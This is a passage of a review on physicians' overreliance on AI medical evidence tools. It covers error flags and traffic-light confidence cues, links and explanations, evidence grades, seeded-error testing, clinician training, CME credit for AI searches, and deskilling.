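Suppose an AI evidence tool gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and doctors accept 40% of the wrong ones, or 20 errors. The hospital then adds a flag for doubtful answers. Doctors now accept only 15% of the wrong answers that have a flag, but 60% of those without one, because they take the missing flag as a sign that the answer is safe. If the flag catches a share *s* of the errors, the number they accept is

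50 × [0.15*s* + 0.60(1 − *s*)] = 30 − 22.5*s*

| Share of errors flagged | Flagged errors accepted | Unflagged errors accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | – | 20 |
| 70% | 5.3 | 9.0 | about 14 |
| 44% | 3.3 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21.0 | about 23 |

In an invented example, doctors accept 40% of the AI's wrong answers when there is no flagging system. With one, they accept 15% of the wrong answers it flags and 60% of those it misses. The system then reduces the errors doctors accept only if it flags more than 44% of them, which is (60 − 40)/(60 − 15). A hospital can put its own percentages into the formula. If doctors still accepted only 40% of the errors the system missed, even a poor flag would help a little.

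Doctors can reasonably check an answer somewhat less carefully when it has no flag. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the flag catches 70% of those errors but also appears on 10% of the right answers, then 15 of the 870 unflagged answers are wrong, or 1.7% instead of 5%. If the flag catches only 30% of errors, 3.9% of unflagged answers are wrong, so a missing flag means very little. Doctors can't tell from the screen what share of errors the flag catches.

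False alarms cause problems too. The better flag marks 130 of the 1,000 answers, and 35 of those are wrong. Checking the 130 at five minutes each takes nearly 11 hours, compared with more than 83 hours for all 1,000. But if the flag also appeared on 40% of the right answers, only 8% of flagged answers would be wrong, and doctors would probably start to ignore it as they do many drug alerts. Doctors may also reject right answers because they are flagged. If they rejected one in ten of the 95 right answers that the better flag marks, they would lose about ten right answers to avoid about six errors.

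### A trial of traffic-light colours

The most direct test of such a signal on physicians is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). It follows a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which examined whether errors in a model's advice make AI-trained physicians perform worse.

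The new trial involved 72 physicians in Pakistan, all with at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT or a similar model. Each worked through six written cases. For each case, physicians could open or ignore an on-screen panel containing ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation, and they could also use conventional references. The researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. They prepared all the text in advance, so every physician saw the same advice and nobody could ask the model follow-up questions.

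The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues when they opened the panel. The first, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks. The second, below it, was a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light for that particular recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

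#### How the colours worked

The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives the rules for the colours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the mean of the three ratings determined the colour. The ratings in this table are invented, with ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy assumed to be 90%.

| Colour | Rule | Example ratings | Mean |
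|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Mean below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | 95%, 90%, 70% | 85% |
| Orange | Mean at or above the benchmark but below 100% | 100%, 100%, 75% | 91.7% |
| Green | Mean of 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |

In the orange example, one model may have found a real fault, but the other two models' ratings raise the mean, so its rating would have to fall below 70% to turn the light red. Using the lowest rating instead of the mean would catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Green requires a 100% rating from all three models, so many sound recommendations could end up orange.

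One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, had also written the advice, so only two were independent of it. A model that makes a mistake because of a gap in its training may well rate that mistake highly. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors, but it could matter a great deal in practice.

Models from different companies also share some of their mistakes. Suppose each of three raters misses 30% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of wrong answers, but if they miss the same ones, that figure is 30%. A planted error that contradicts standard textbooks may be easy for all of them to spot. The traffic light could therefore do worse on a tool's natural errors than it did in the trial.

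#### What the 7.6 points cover

According to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration, physicians received a percentage score for each case. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, and a reasonable one earned 9. Each plausible diagnosis, correct finding for or against it, and suitable next step earned at most one point. The score therefore depends heavily on the final diagnosis. It measures the quality of the physician's reasoning rather than whether she accepted the planted error.

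The 7.6 points are probably an average over all six cases, since the abstract gives a single figure and doesn't limit it to certain cases. The registration describes a case-by-case comparison of the two groups and doesn't limit it to the flawed recommendations. The stated aim is less clear, because it refers to "clinical vignettes that include deliberately flawed LLM recommendations", which could mean all six cases or only three of them.

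If so, quite different results could have produced the overall gain. Physicians with the cues might have gained 15.2 points on the flawed cases and nothing on the sound ones. They might have gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost 4.8 on the sound ones, because an orange light led them to reject good advice. Or they might have gained 7.6 points on both, because red lights made them doubt bad advice and green lights made them trust good advice. A hospital would want to know which of these happened before copying the design, and only separate scores for flawed and sound advice can show that.

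#### Two cues in one group

The same physicians saw both cues, so the trial can't separate their effects, and either could account for the whole gain. The benchmark figure is the same for every answer, so it resembles a fixed warning. Only the rating and its colour vary. Standard safety warnings also stayed on the screen when the light was green, and the registration doesn't mention them for the control group.

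Four groups would have separated the effects of the two cues: one group seeing neither cue, one seeing only the first, one seeing only the second, and one seeing both. Each group would have had only 18 of the 72 physicians, but the researchers could still have estimated each cue's effect by comparing the 36 physicians who saw it with the 36 who didn't, provided the cues didn't alter each other's effect.

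The small number of cases is a more serious limit. Everyone in the group with the cues saw the same six recommendations, so the trial tested only six colour cues. If the three flawed recommendations were red, the result shows the effect of an accurate signal. The abstract doesn't give their colours, and in another six cases the colours might have matched the flaws less closely.

Qazi and colleagues dated their protocol December 2025, before they enrolled anyone, so they are less likely to have chosen the outcome to suit the results. They planned for about 50 physicians and enrolled 72, which is harmless unless they decided to continue after looking at the data. The trial is good evidence that cues beside an AI answer can improve physicians' work on written cases, but the confidence interval includes gains too small to matter much.

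### Links to sources

AI evidence tools attach links to nearly every answer, so the presence of links hardly distinguishes one answer from another. The useful information is in the source, which a doctor sees only by opening the link.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links and explanations on 308 members of the US public. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from "Theta", an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

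| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones when they had no other information. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers looked more plausible.

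Without an explanation, links increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But an AI evidence tool always gives some explanation, so it is fairer to compare explanations with and without links. Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points, to 76.9%. That is almost the same as for answers given with neither links nor an explanation, so the links roughly cancelled the extra overreliance that came with the explanation.

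Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, even though the study gave them four answers with links. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no links. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the difference may not be due entirely to clicking.

Even people who opened a source went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, but some participants presumably didn't find the sentence that mattered. A link to the exact passage might work better than a link to a long document, though Kim and colleagues didn't compare the two.

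Links and explanations also made people feel they had finished. When Theta gave a wrong answer with neither, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. When the wrong answer had both, 25.6% did, and participants were more confident in their own answers.

Links can do harm when the source appears to support a wrong answer. In the CORA study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when they thought a citation supported it. This is compatible with the study of Theta, because Theta's sources often contradicted its wrong answers and so could reveal the errors, whereas the CORA physicians had found passages that seemed to support the wrong advice.

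### Explanations

In the experiment with Theta, an explanation without links raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. One would expect this if explanations in general persuade people, and sound ones persuade them somewhat more.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found a similar pattern in 257 medical students in China. The students chose one of five drugs for a patient, although the preprint often calls them physicians and their task diagnosis. Choosing a drug is closer than most study tasks to what doctors ask an AI evidence tool. Each student handled 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions, and divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right about 73% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned students to see it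 with or without an explanation.

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Students also became more certain of their choices when they saw an explanation for wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues say this happened because the explanations sounded equally convincing whether the advice was right or wrong.

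The average effect was still a gain of 3.3 points, because the advice was right much more often than it was wrong. If the same effects held for a tool that is right 95% of the time, explanations would add about 6.0 correct decisions in every 100 and remove about 0.2. They would do more harm than good only if each correct decision lost did more than 24 times as much harm as each one gained did good. The effects might not stay the same for a more accurate tool, but a hospital shouldn't remove explanations just because they increase overreliance. It should look for another safeguard against the wrong advice that explanations make more persuasive.

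Khanna and colleagues also tested whether probabilities make people more cautious. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw two drugs with percentages, such as atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30% for a man with a previous heart attack and very high triglycerides. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered scores by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without them. A confidence figure may therefore give little protection if persuasive prose follows it, which is a reason to test any confidence display together with the text that doctors will see. This doesn't contradict the traffic-light trial, where a panel of models rated the recommendation after it was written.

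As a remedy, the preprint proposes showing explanations selectively, for instance only when the AI's confidence is high. The researchers estimated the benefit of this approach by calculation and didn't test it on anyone. It would suit an AI evidence tool poorly, because a doctor needs the reasoning and sources most when the answer is doubtful. Hiding them could also conflict with the FDA's condition that a clinician be able to review the basis of each recommendation.

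#### Step-by-step reasoning

Some experiments have found explanations more helpful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with images and a short history. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

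Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Radiologists given the list of five diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, which was not a significant difference.

The step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 80% of cases against 75% for the plain diagnosis, so radiologists who always followed the advice would have scored 5 points higher with it. Most of the 7.2-point difference could therefore come from more accurate advice rather than from a better understanding of it. The difference also lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

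Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. A rise in average accuracy only weakly supports this, because Khanna and colleagues also found one, even though explanations made their students worse at handling errors. But the radiologists were experts with the images in front of them, and could compare each step of the explanation with what they saw. A doctor reading about an unfamiliar drug has no such independent evidence unless she reads the label.

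#### Explanations drawn on images

In medical imaging, an explanation is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the software's output. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps in their randomised study of 457 clinicians, who judged the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Systematically biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps and 11.3 without them, but the difference was not significant. *AI Consilium* also cites the study as evidence that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

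The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study with a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

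A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the output, but the clinician still has to work out whether that part supports the conclusion. The nearest equivalent in an AI summary is a highlighted passage in a source, which is easier to judge because the clinician can read it and compare it with the claim. The results for heatmaps therefore apply only loosely to highlighted passages.

### Contradictions within an answer

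Readers can sometimes tell from an explanation that the answer is wrong. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the explanations for right answers did.

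Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself, even though the contradictory explanations included statements that disproved the answer. The contradictions arose naturally when ChatGPT wrote the text, so they were confined to three questions, and other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

Doctors could miss a contradiction more easily in a long, technical summary. In the heart failure example, the first line of an answer might give a starting dose of 49/51 mg, while a later paragraph says that patients with an eGFR under 30 start on 24/26 mg. A hurried doctor may read only the first line. Software could compare the statements and highlight the two doses together. Kim and colleagues suggest that highlighting inconsistencies is promising, but their experiment didn't include it, so the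 results show only what people notice for themselves.

Software could also put the same question to the model several times and flag answers that change. In a preliminary study of 16 people by Kim and colleagues, some participants asked ChatGPT the same question again and trusted it less when its answer changed. Repeating the question can catch guesses, but not a mistake the model makes every time, for example because the search never retrieves the label's paragraph on kidney impairment.

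Some contradictions reflect honest disagreement between sources rather than error. The US Preventive Services Task Force and the American Diabetes Association, for example, recommend different doses of aspirin in pregnancy, and a good answer should report both. A flag that marks such disagreement as a fault would push doctors towards tools that hide it.

### Evidence grades

In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which automatically rates the quality of the studies an answer cites. A low grade beside a firm claim gives a doctor a reason to doubt the claim, which the wording of an AI summary rarely does.

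EvidenceGrade rates the cited studies, so it doesn't show whether the answer represents them correctly. PARADIGM-HF, the main trial of sacubitril/valsartan, would deserve a high rating even if the answer citing it gave the woman with heart failure the wrong starting dose.

A doctor has to establish five things when she checks a summary, and a grade helps with only one of them, the strength of the study. She couldn't tell from a grade, for example, that an answer in favour of stents had left out the COURAGE trial.

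A high grade might increase overreliance if doctors read it as a grade for the answer rather than for the cited study. Some of Theta's users said the mere presence of links made its answers more credible, and a good grade beside a link could strengthen that impression. This remains a guess, because no published trial appears to have tested whether evidence grades change what clinicians accept. A clear label such as "quality of the cited study" would be a simple precaution.

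A signal showing how well the cited sources support an answer would be more useful against misrepresented sources. The automated check that Zhang and colleagues ran on quotes from guidelines suggests this is technically possible. A tool could run a similar check before showing an answer and mark each sentence as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. Many true sentences would get a poor mark because models often add correct details that their quotes don't contain, but doctors would at least know which details to look up.

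Marks on individual sentences cannot show that a summary has left something out. If a summary gives the right dose but omits the 36-hour wait after enalapril, every sentence could still get the highest mark. A rating of the whole answer, like the traffic light, can in principle reflect an omission, but only if the models that produce the rating can detect what is missing.

### Testing a signal before relying on it

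A hospital considering a signal needs two measurements. The first is the share of the tool's errors that the signal catches. If a check of real answers finds 10 errors and the signal flagged seven, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 40% to 89%. That range includes the 44% break-even point in the worked example, so the signal could be useless or worse. If the signal flagged 35 of 50 errors, the interval would run from about 56% to 81%.

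If 5% of answers are wrong, finding 50 wrong ones means checking about 1,000 answers, which takes more than 83 hours at five minutes each. Several hospitals could share the work, or a vendor could do it and publish the results. Planting errors is quicker than finding real ones, but the signal may detect planted errors more easily than the tool's own errors.

The second measurement is how clinicians respond to the signal. The hospital can find this out with a seeded-error test in which half of the clinicians see the signal and half don't. Some of the seeded errors must have no flag. Otherwise, the test will measure how much flags help clinicians but not the harm done when they check unflagged answers less carefully. The test should also include correct answers that are flagged, to measure how often clinicians reject good advice.

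## Training and continuing education

A course that teaches clinicians to judge AI output could safeguard against overreliance. However, clinicians can now earn continuing medical education (CME) credit, which they must log to keep a licence or certification, by asking an AI evidence tool questions. A doctor could earn a year's worth of credit this way without ever seeing an example of an AI error.

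### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most informative trial on training courses, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

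| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had only 22 physicians. These physicians were clearly still susceptible to wrong advice after the training.

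The averages also understate the drop in scores on the three flawed cases, because they cover all six. If the physicians who received errors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, about 23 points below the others. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors misled only those who consulted it, those physicians lost roughly 33 points on the flawed cases.

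The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or, say, 25. Sánchez likewise interprets the trial as evidence that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but not as evidence that training is ineffective.

Like the mammogram and X-ray experiments, the trial had no group working without AI, so the 23-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 75% on the three cases with flawed advice, wrong advice accounts for 13 of the 23 points. If they would have scored 60%, it did no harm on average.

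*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, included a group without AI, which the later trial lacked. Physicians with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%, and those who could also use a language model scored 71.4%. Physicians given wrong AI advice in the later trial scored above 42.6%, but this is weak evidence that they did better than they would have without AI. The two trials probably differed in their cases or scoring, since physicians with ordinary AI advice scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one.

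All physicians in the earlier trial had taken the training and only their access to the model varied, so the results do not support the abstract's conclusion that they show a critical need for AI education. The adjusted gain of 27.5 points was larger than the gain in an American trial by Goh and colleagues, in which, Sánchez reports, access to GPT-4 raised the median score only from 74% to 76%. But the American physicians started much higher and had less room to improve, so the difference can't be attributed to the course.

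### Other studies of AI courses

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested a 1.5-hour online course on 326 physicians from 39 countries. They took a test of clinical decisions, attended the course, and did better on a second test taken with AI, so the gain combines the effects of the course and of having AI. Afterward, physicians also rated AI as more accurate and were more willing to use it. That is welcome only if they also became better at spotting wrong AI answers, which a higher average score can't show.

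The researchers considered adding a group that used AI without taking the course. They judged it impractical because few physicians would sit through long tests with no education in return. A waiting list would probably solve this problem. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, would take both tests first and the course afterward.

Even short training may improve how doctors use a model. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents used a language model to help interpret brain MRI scans. Before a ten-minute tutorial, they did not do significantly better with the model than with an ordinary internet search. After the tutorial they did, and nearly all their queries had become specific instructions. Some of the gain may have come from practice. The tutorial seems to have taught residents to get better answers from the model, which prevents some errors but doesn't help a doctor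 recognise the rest.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, so more than a quarter of the changes were harmful. Students in both of these groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Apparently, they could tell that the AI had influenced them but not whether it had helped. Because every student attended the lecture, its effect is unknown.

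*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study outside medicine that did have a control group, tested a role-playing exercise about how language models learn. People who did the exercise scored higher overall than the control group on an AI-literacy questionnaire (55.2 against 51.4), with clear gains in understanding AI concepts. Their scores for detecting AI (5.16 against 4.89) and recognising AI persuasion (5.53 against 5.42) were not significantly higher. A course can evidently teach people about AI without making them much more alert to it, and a hospital that evaluates its course with a knowledge quiz could easily miss this.

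Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one trial, by Qazi and colleagues, relevant to whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. The traffic-light trial that followed also enrolled only AI-trained physicians, so it can't be used to compare them with untrained ones. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to a course and then measured how often they followed wrong advice.

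Clinical experience may protect doctors from automation bias more than knowledge of AI does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of automation bias among residents at the higher training level were 0.09 times those at the lower level. If half of the junior residents' decisions showed the bias, about 8% of the senior residents' would. The study had only 20 residents, so the true difference could be much smaller, but its direction fits the mammogram and X-ray experiments. A 20-hour course can't give doctors years of clinical experience, but it could teach them what to look up when they lack it.

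### A module that trains checking

Several publications recommend having clinicians practise with incorrect AI answers instead of only hearing about them. *AI overuse undermines young doctors* (2026) describes a proposal for "confidence-calibration laboratories", where students accept, modify or reject a mix of correct and deliberately flawed answers and justify each decision from primary sources. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, and Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk* recommends exercises in which students find and explain AI errors. Gaube and colleagues suggested a library of test cases that shows a system's strengths and weaknesses, but called its design an open question.

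In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) surveyed final-year students. The students judged GPT-3.5's answers to ten clinical scenarios, five of which it had answered incorrectly, and identified the earlier teaching that had helped them. The survey did not test whether practice in judging AI answers reduces overreliance.

There is a good reason to expect practice to do more than a lecture. In ordinary use, a doctor may notice an error only once every few months, but practice can show her five in an hour. A module for an AI evidence tool might look like this:

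| Stage | What the clinician does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Writes plans for 15 invented patients with the help of AI summaries, three of which contain errors | 30 minutes |
| Practice | Accepts, corrects or rejects 12 summaries, five of them wrong, and copies out the source sentence that decides the matter | 1 hour, with feedback |
| Retest | Writes plans for 15 new patients, again with three wrong summaries | 30 minutes, three to six months later |

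Practice errors, like those in any seeded-error test, should resemble the tool's own, and about half should be omissions, because people may stop looking for what a system doesn't mention. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. In cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers found a median of 71% of cancers when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts.

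Some of the wrong summaries used in training should include citations that seem to support them, because physicians in the CORA study accepted this kind of wrong advice most often. A clinician who has practised only on claims with irrelevant sources would be unprepared for it.

Feedback should come immediately after each summary and include the correct answer with its source. Telling the clinician how the patient fared isn't enough, as the experiments with the invented drug showed. In the heart failure example, a doctor who accepts the summary that omits the 36-hour gap would then see the paragraph about ACE inhibitors in the drug's label. The feedback should also tell her when she has rejected a sound answer, since otherwise she could do well in the practice by doubting everything.

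Training clinicians to catch an AI tool's errors may also lead them to reject more of its right answers, and scoring only the errors they catch would hide that problem. Suppose that before a training module, clinicians accept 40% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, and that afterwards they accept 20% and reject 15%. If 30 of the tool's next 1,000 answers are wrong, they will accept 6 errors instead of 12, but they will reject about 146 right answers instead of 49. A clinician who rejects a right answer may lose only a few minutes if she looks it up and finds that the tool was correct. If she goes with her own guess instead, the module could do more harm than good.

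A test on the same day would mainly measure alertness, because someone who has just seen five errors in 12 summaries will expect more errors. The retest therefore comes months later, with new patients and a lower share of errors. The Canadian seminar on cognitive forcing showed no benefit a few weeks later, so this training may also show no benefit at the retest.

To test whether the module works, the hospital would have half of its volunteers do the practice only after the retest. If the 140 clinicians in the earlier sample-size example each spent two hours, the test would take 280 hours of clinicians' time, a considerable expense for one hospital but a modest one for a large health system or a vendor.

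### How a search earns credit

American physicians record much of their continuing education as AMA PRA Category 1 Credits. The American Medical Association (AMA) sets the rules for the credit, and the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits organisations that award it. A one-hour lecture normally earns one credit. Physicians can also earn credit by looking up a question about their own work, a format called internet point-of-care learning. Each three-part cycle of this learning earns half a credit under the AMA's rules for education providers (AMA, 2013).

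In LMU-DCOM's *Internet Point of Care (PoC)* (2015), a programme at an osteopathic medical school in Tennessee, the physician documented a clinical question, identified the relevant sources among those she had consulted, and described how she applied the findings and whether they changed anything. She listed the one to three most relevant articles on the school's credit form. In Medical College of Wisconsin's *Internet Point of Care (POC) CME*, the physician also assesses how useful each source was for her question.

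Commercial versions can require less. According to AMBOSS's *Internet Point-of-Care*, the medical reference company offers credit for reading its articles from April 2026 to March 2027. The activity's stated objective includes critically evaluating evidence. To earn half a credit, a physician reads an article, answers two questions about the goal and result of her search, and fills in a short evaluation when she claims the credit. She can earn credit twice for the same article if she looked up two different questions.

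The publisher McGraw-Hill offered a point-of-care programme with a maximum of 200 credits, equivalent to 400 searches at half a credit each.

### Credit from OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

OpenEvidence launched an education platform in July 2026 that awards credit for reflecting on searches. It is free to physicians, nurse practitioners and physician associates whose identity the company has verified. The accredited provider is AKH, which ACCME and its pharmacy and nursing equivalents jointly accredit. Some specialty boards also accept the activity towards maintenance of certification, which physicians need to remain board-certified.

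The clinician starts with a question she has already asked. She considers how the material relates to her practice, identifies a key learning point, and records how the information affects her reasoning, knowledge or future decisions. The platform links her reflection to the topics her specialty board expects its members to know.

Clinicians earn half a CME credit for each search in UpToDate Expert AI and redeem the credits later, according to NYU Langone Health's *CME Credit Now Available with UpToDate Expert AI*, which presents this as a way to stay current "without adding any extra steps to your workflow". ACCME accredits the tool for physicians, and the American Association of Nurse Practitioners does so for nurse practitioners.

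The providers argue that people learn best from questions they need to answer. Mondira Ray, a physician and senior vice president at OpenEvidence, says that "the best learning in medicine comes from real patient care". Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tools need to include CME credits* (2026) adds that clinicians save time when they can earn credit as they work.

In *Teaching and Evaluating Point of Care Learning with an Internet-Based Clinical-Question Portfolio*, Green, Reddy and Holmboe (2009) described a portfolio of physicians' own clinical questions, which they developed as an alternative to the open-book exams then used for recertification. They argued that the exams were unlikely to change practice and often covered topics irrelevant to a physician's patients.

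There is a strong argument for building continuing education around real clinical questions, because a doctor treating a patient with heart failure almost certainly has more reason to remember a drug dose than one answering a quiz. But in 2009, a physician who looked something up still had to find and read the source, and some of what she learned may have come from doing so. An AI evidence tool now does that work for her.

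### Whether the credit rewards checking

None of the reflection steps in OpenEvidence's announcement requires the clinician to open a source. Suppose the tool wrongly gives 49/51 mg as the starting dose for the woman with heart failure. Her doctor could write, "Key point: start at 49/51 mg even with poor kidney function. I will use this in future patients." Under the steps as announced, the doctor could earn credit for learning a dangerous mistake. Reflection is normally meant to help clinicians remember what they learn, so writing the mistake down may also help the doctor remember it.

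Doctors earn half a credit for each answer they read, whether or not they check it, so they earn credit fastest by not checking. A doctor who reads an answer in one minute and moves on earns 30 credits an hour. If she spends another five minutes checking an important claim, the rate falls to 5 an hour. Few doctors would skip a check for this reason alone, but they get no extra credit for making one.

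Giving doctors credit for each search could also encourage them to search more. The incentive is probably weak, because doctors already search so much. California, for example, requires physicians to complete 50 hours of continuing education every two years. At half a credit per search, 100 searches would meet that requirement, and a doctor who makes 40 searches a month would reach 100 in two and a half months. After that, she would not need the credit from further searches. The credit may do more to attract doctors to a particular tool, or keep them using it, than to increase how much they search overall.

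A more serious problem is that a doctor who can meet her continuing education requirement with searches she would have made anyway has little reason to spend an hour practising on seeded errors for a single credit. A hospital that wants its staff to do this training would probably have to make it compulsory, for instance by requiring it before turning on a tool it has bought.

Accreditors could make the credit more useful by also asking "Which sentence in which source supports the point you will use?" and "What did you check that the answer left out?" The first question resembles the LMU-DCOM form's request for relevant articles. A doctor could answer it by copying a citation she hadn't read, so reviewers would need to compare a sample of the entries with the sources. The entries would also include a doctor's own account of what she checked, which usage records can't provide.

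A hospital should also ask whether advertisements appear beside answers that earn credit. Education that carries ACCME credit is supposed to be free of commercial influence, and Wolters Kluwer lists this independence as a benefit of accredited education. OpenEvidence's main product depends on advertising by drug and device makers. Its announcement doesn't explain how the company separates that advertising from the searches that clinicians later reflect on.

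### Skills that fade

Sánchez found only one study that directly measured whether doctors lose skill after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

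The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the rate had stayed at 28.4%, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

But the study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the two sets of patients may have differed. Doctors might, for example, have used the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the procedures without it. Adjusting for known differences did not remove the decline, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts.

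Some loss of unaided skill can be acceptable if the tool is nearly always available. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial in which this type of software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the same doctors had that 14.4-point gain with the software and the Polish loss of 6.0 points without it, they would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used the software in at least 30% of procedures. This calculation combines results from different patients and countries, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the software's benefit.

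Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from judging a summary of medical literature, and no comparable figures exist for doctors' ability to find a trial, read its methods or notice a missing warning. However, doctors can lose access to AI tools. When OpenEvidence left the EU and the UK, doctors there had to go back to other references at short notice.

### Skills that trainees may never acquire

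Young doctors are the heaviest users of OpenEvidence, so some of them may never learn to answer a clinical question without such a tool. Clinical knowledge seems to help doctors recognise a wrong answer, as the mammogram experiment suggested. If early reliance on AI keeps trainees from building that knowledge, they could still be as easy to mislead as beginners after years of practice.

There is almost no direct evidence that language models weaken trainees' diagnostic reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies and warns that this may happen when trainees use the models as a source of ready answers. Many of those studies were exploratory or descriptive, and few could have measured such an effect. The Polish study isn't evidence about trainees, because its doctors had learned the skill before the software arrived.

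The evidence that AI helps students learn is equally thin. Hayden and colleagues found that the students who were least accurate on their own gained most from the chatbot. That could mean that AI helps weaker students learn, but the researchers measured accuracy on the same case, with the chatbot's advice still fresh. They would have needed to test the students later, on a new case without AI, to find out what the students had learned.

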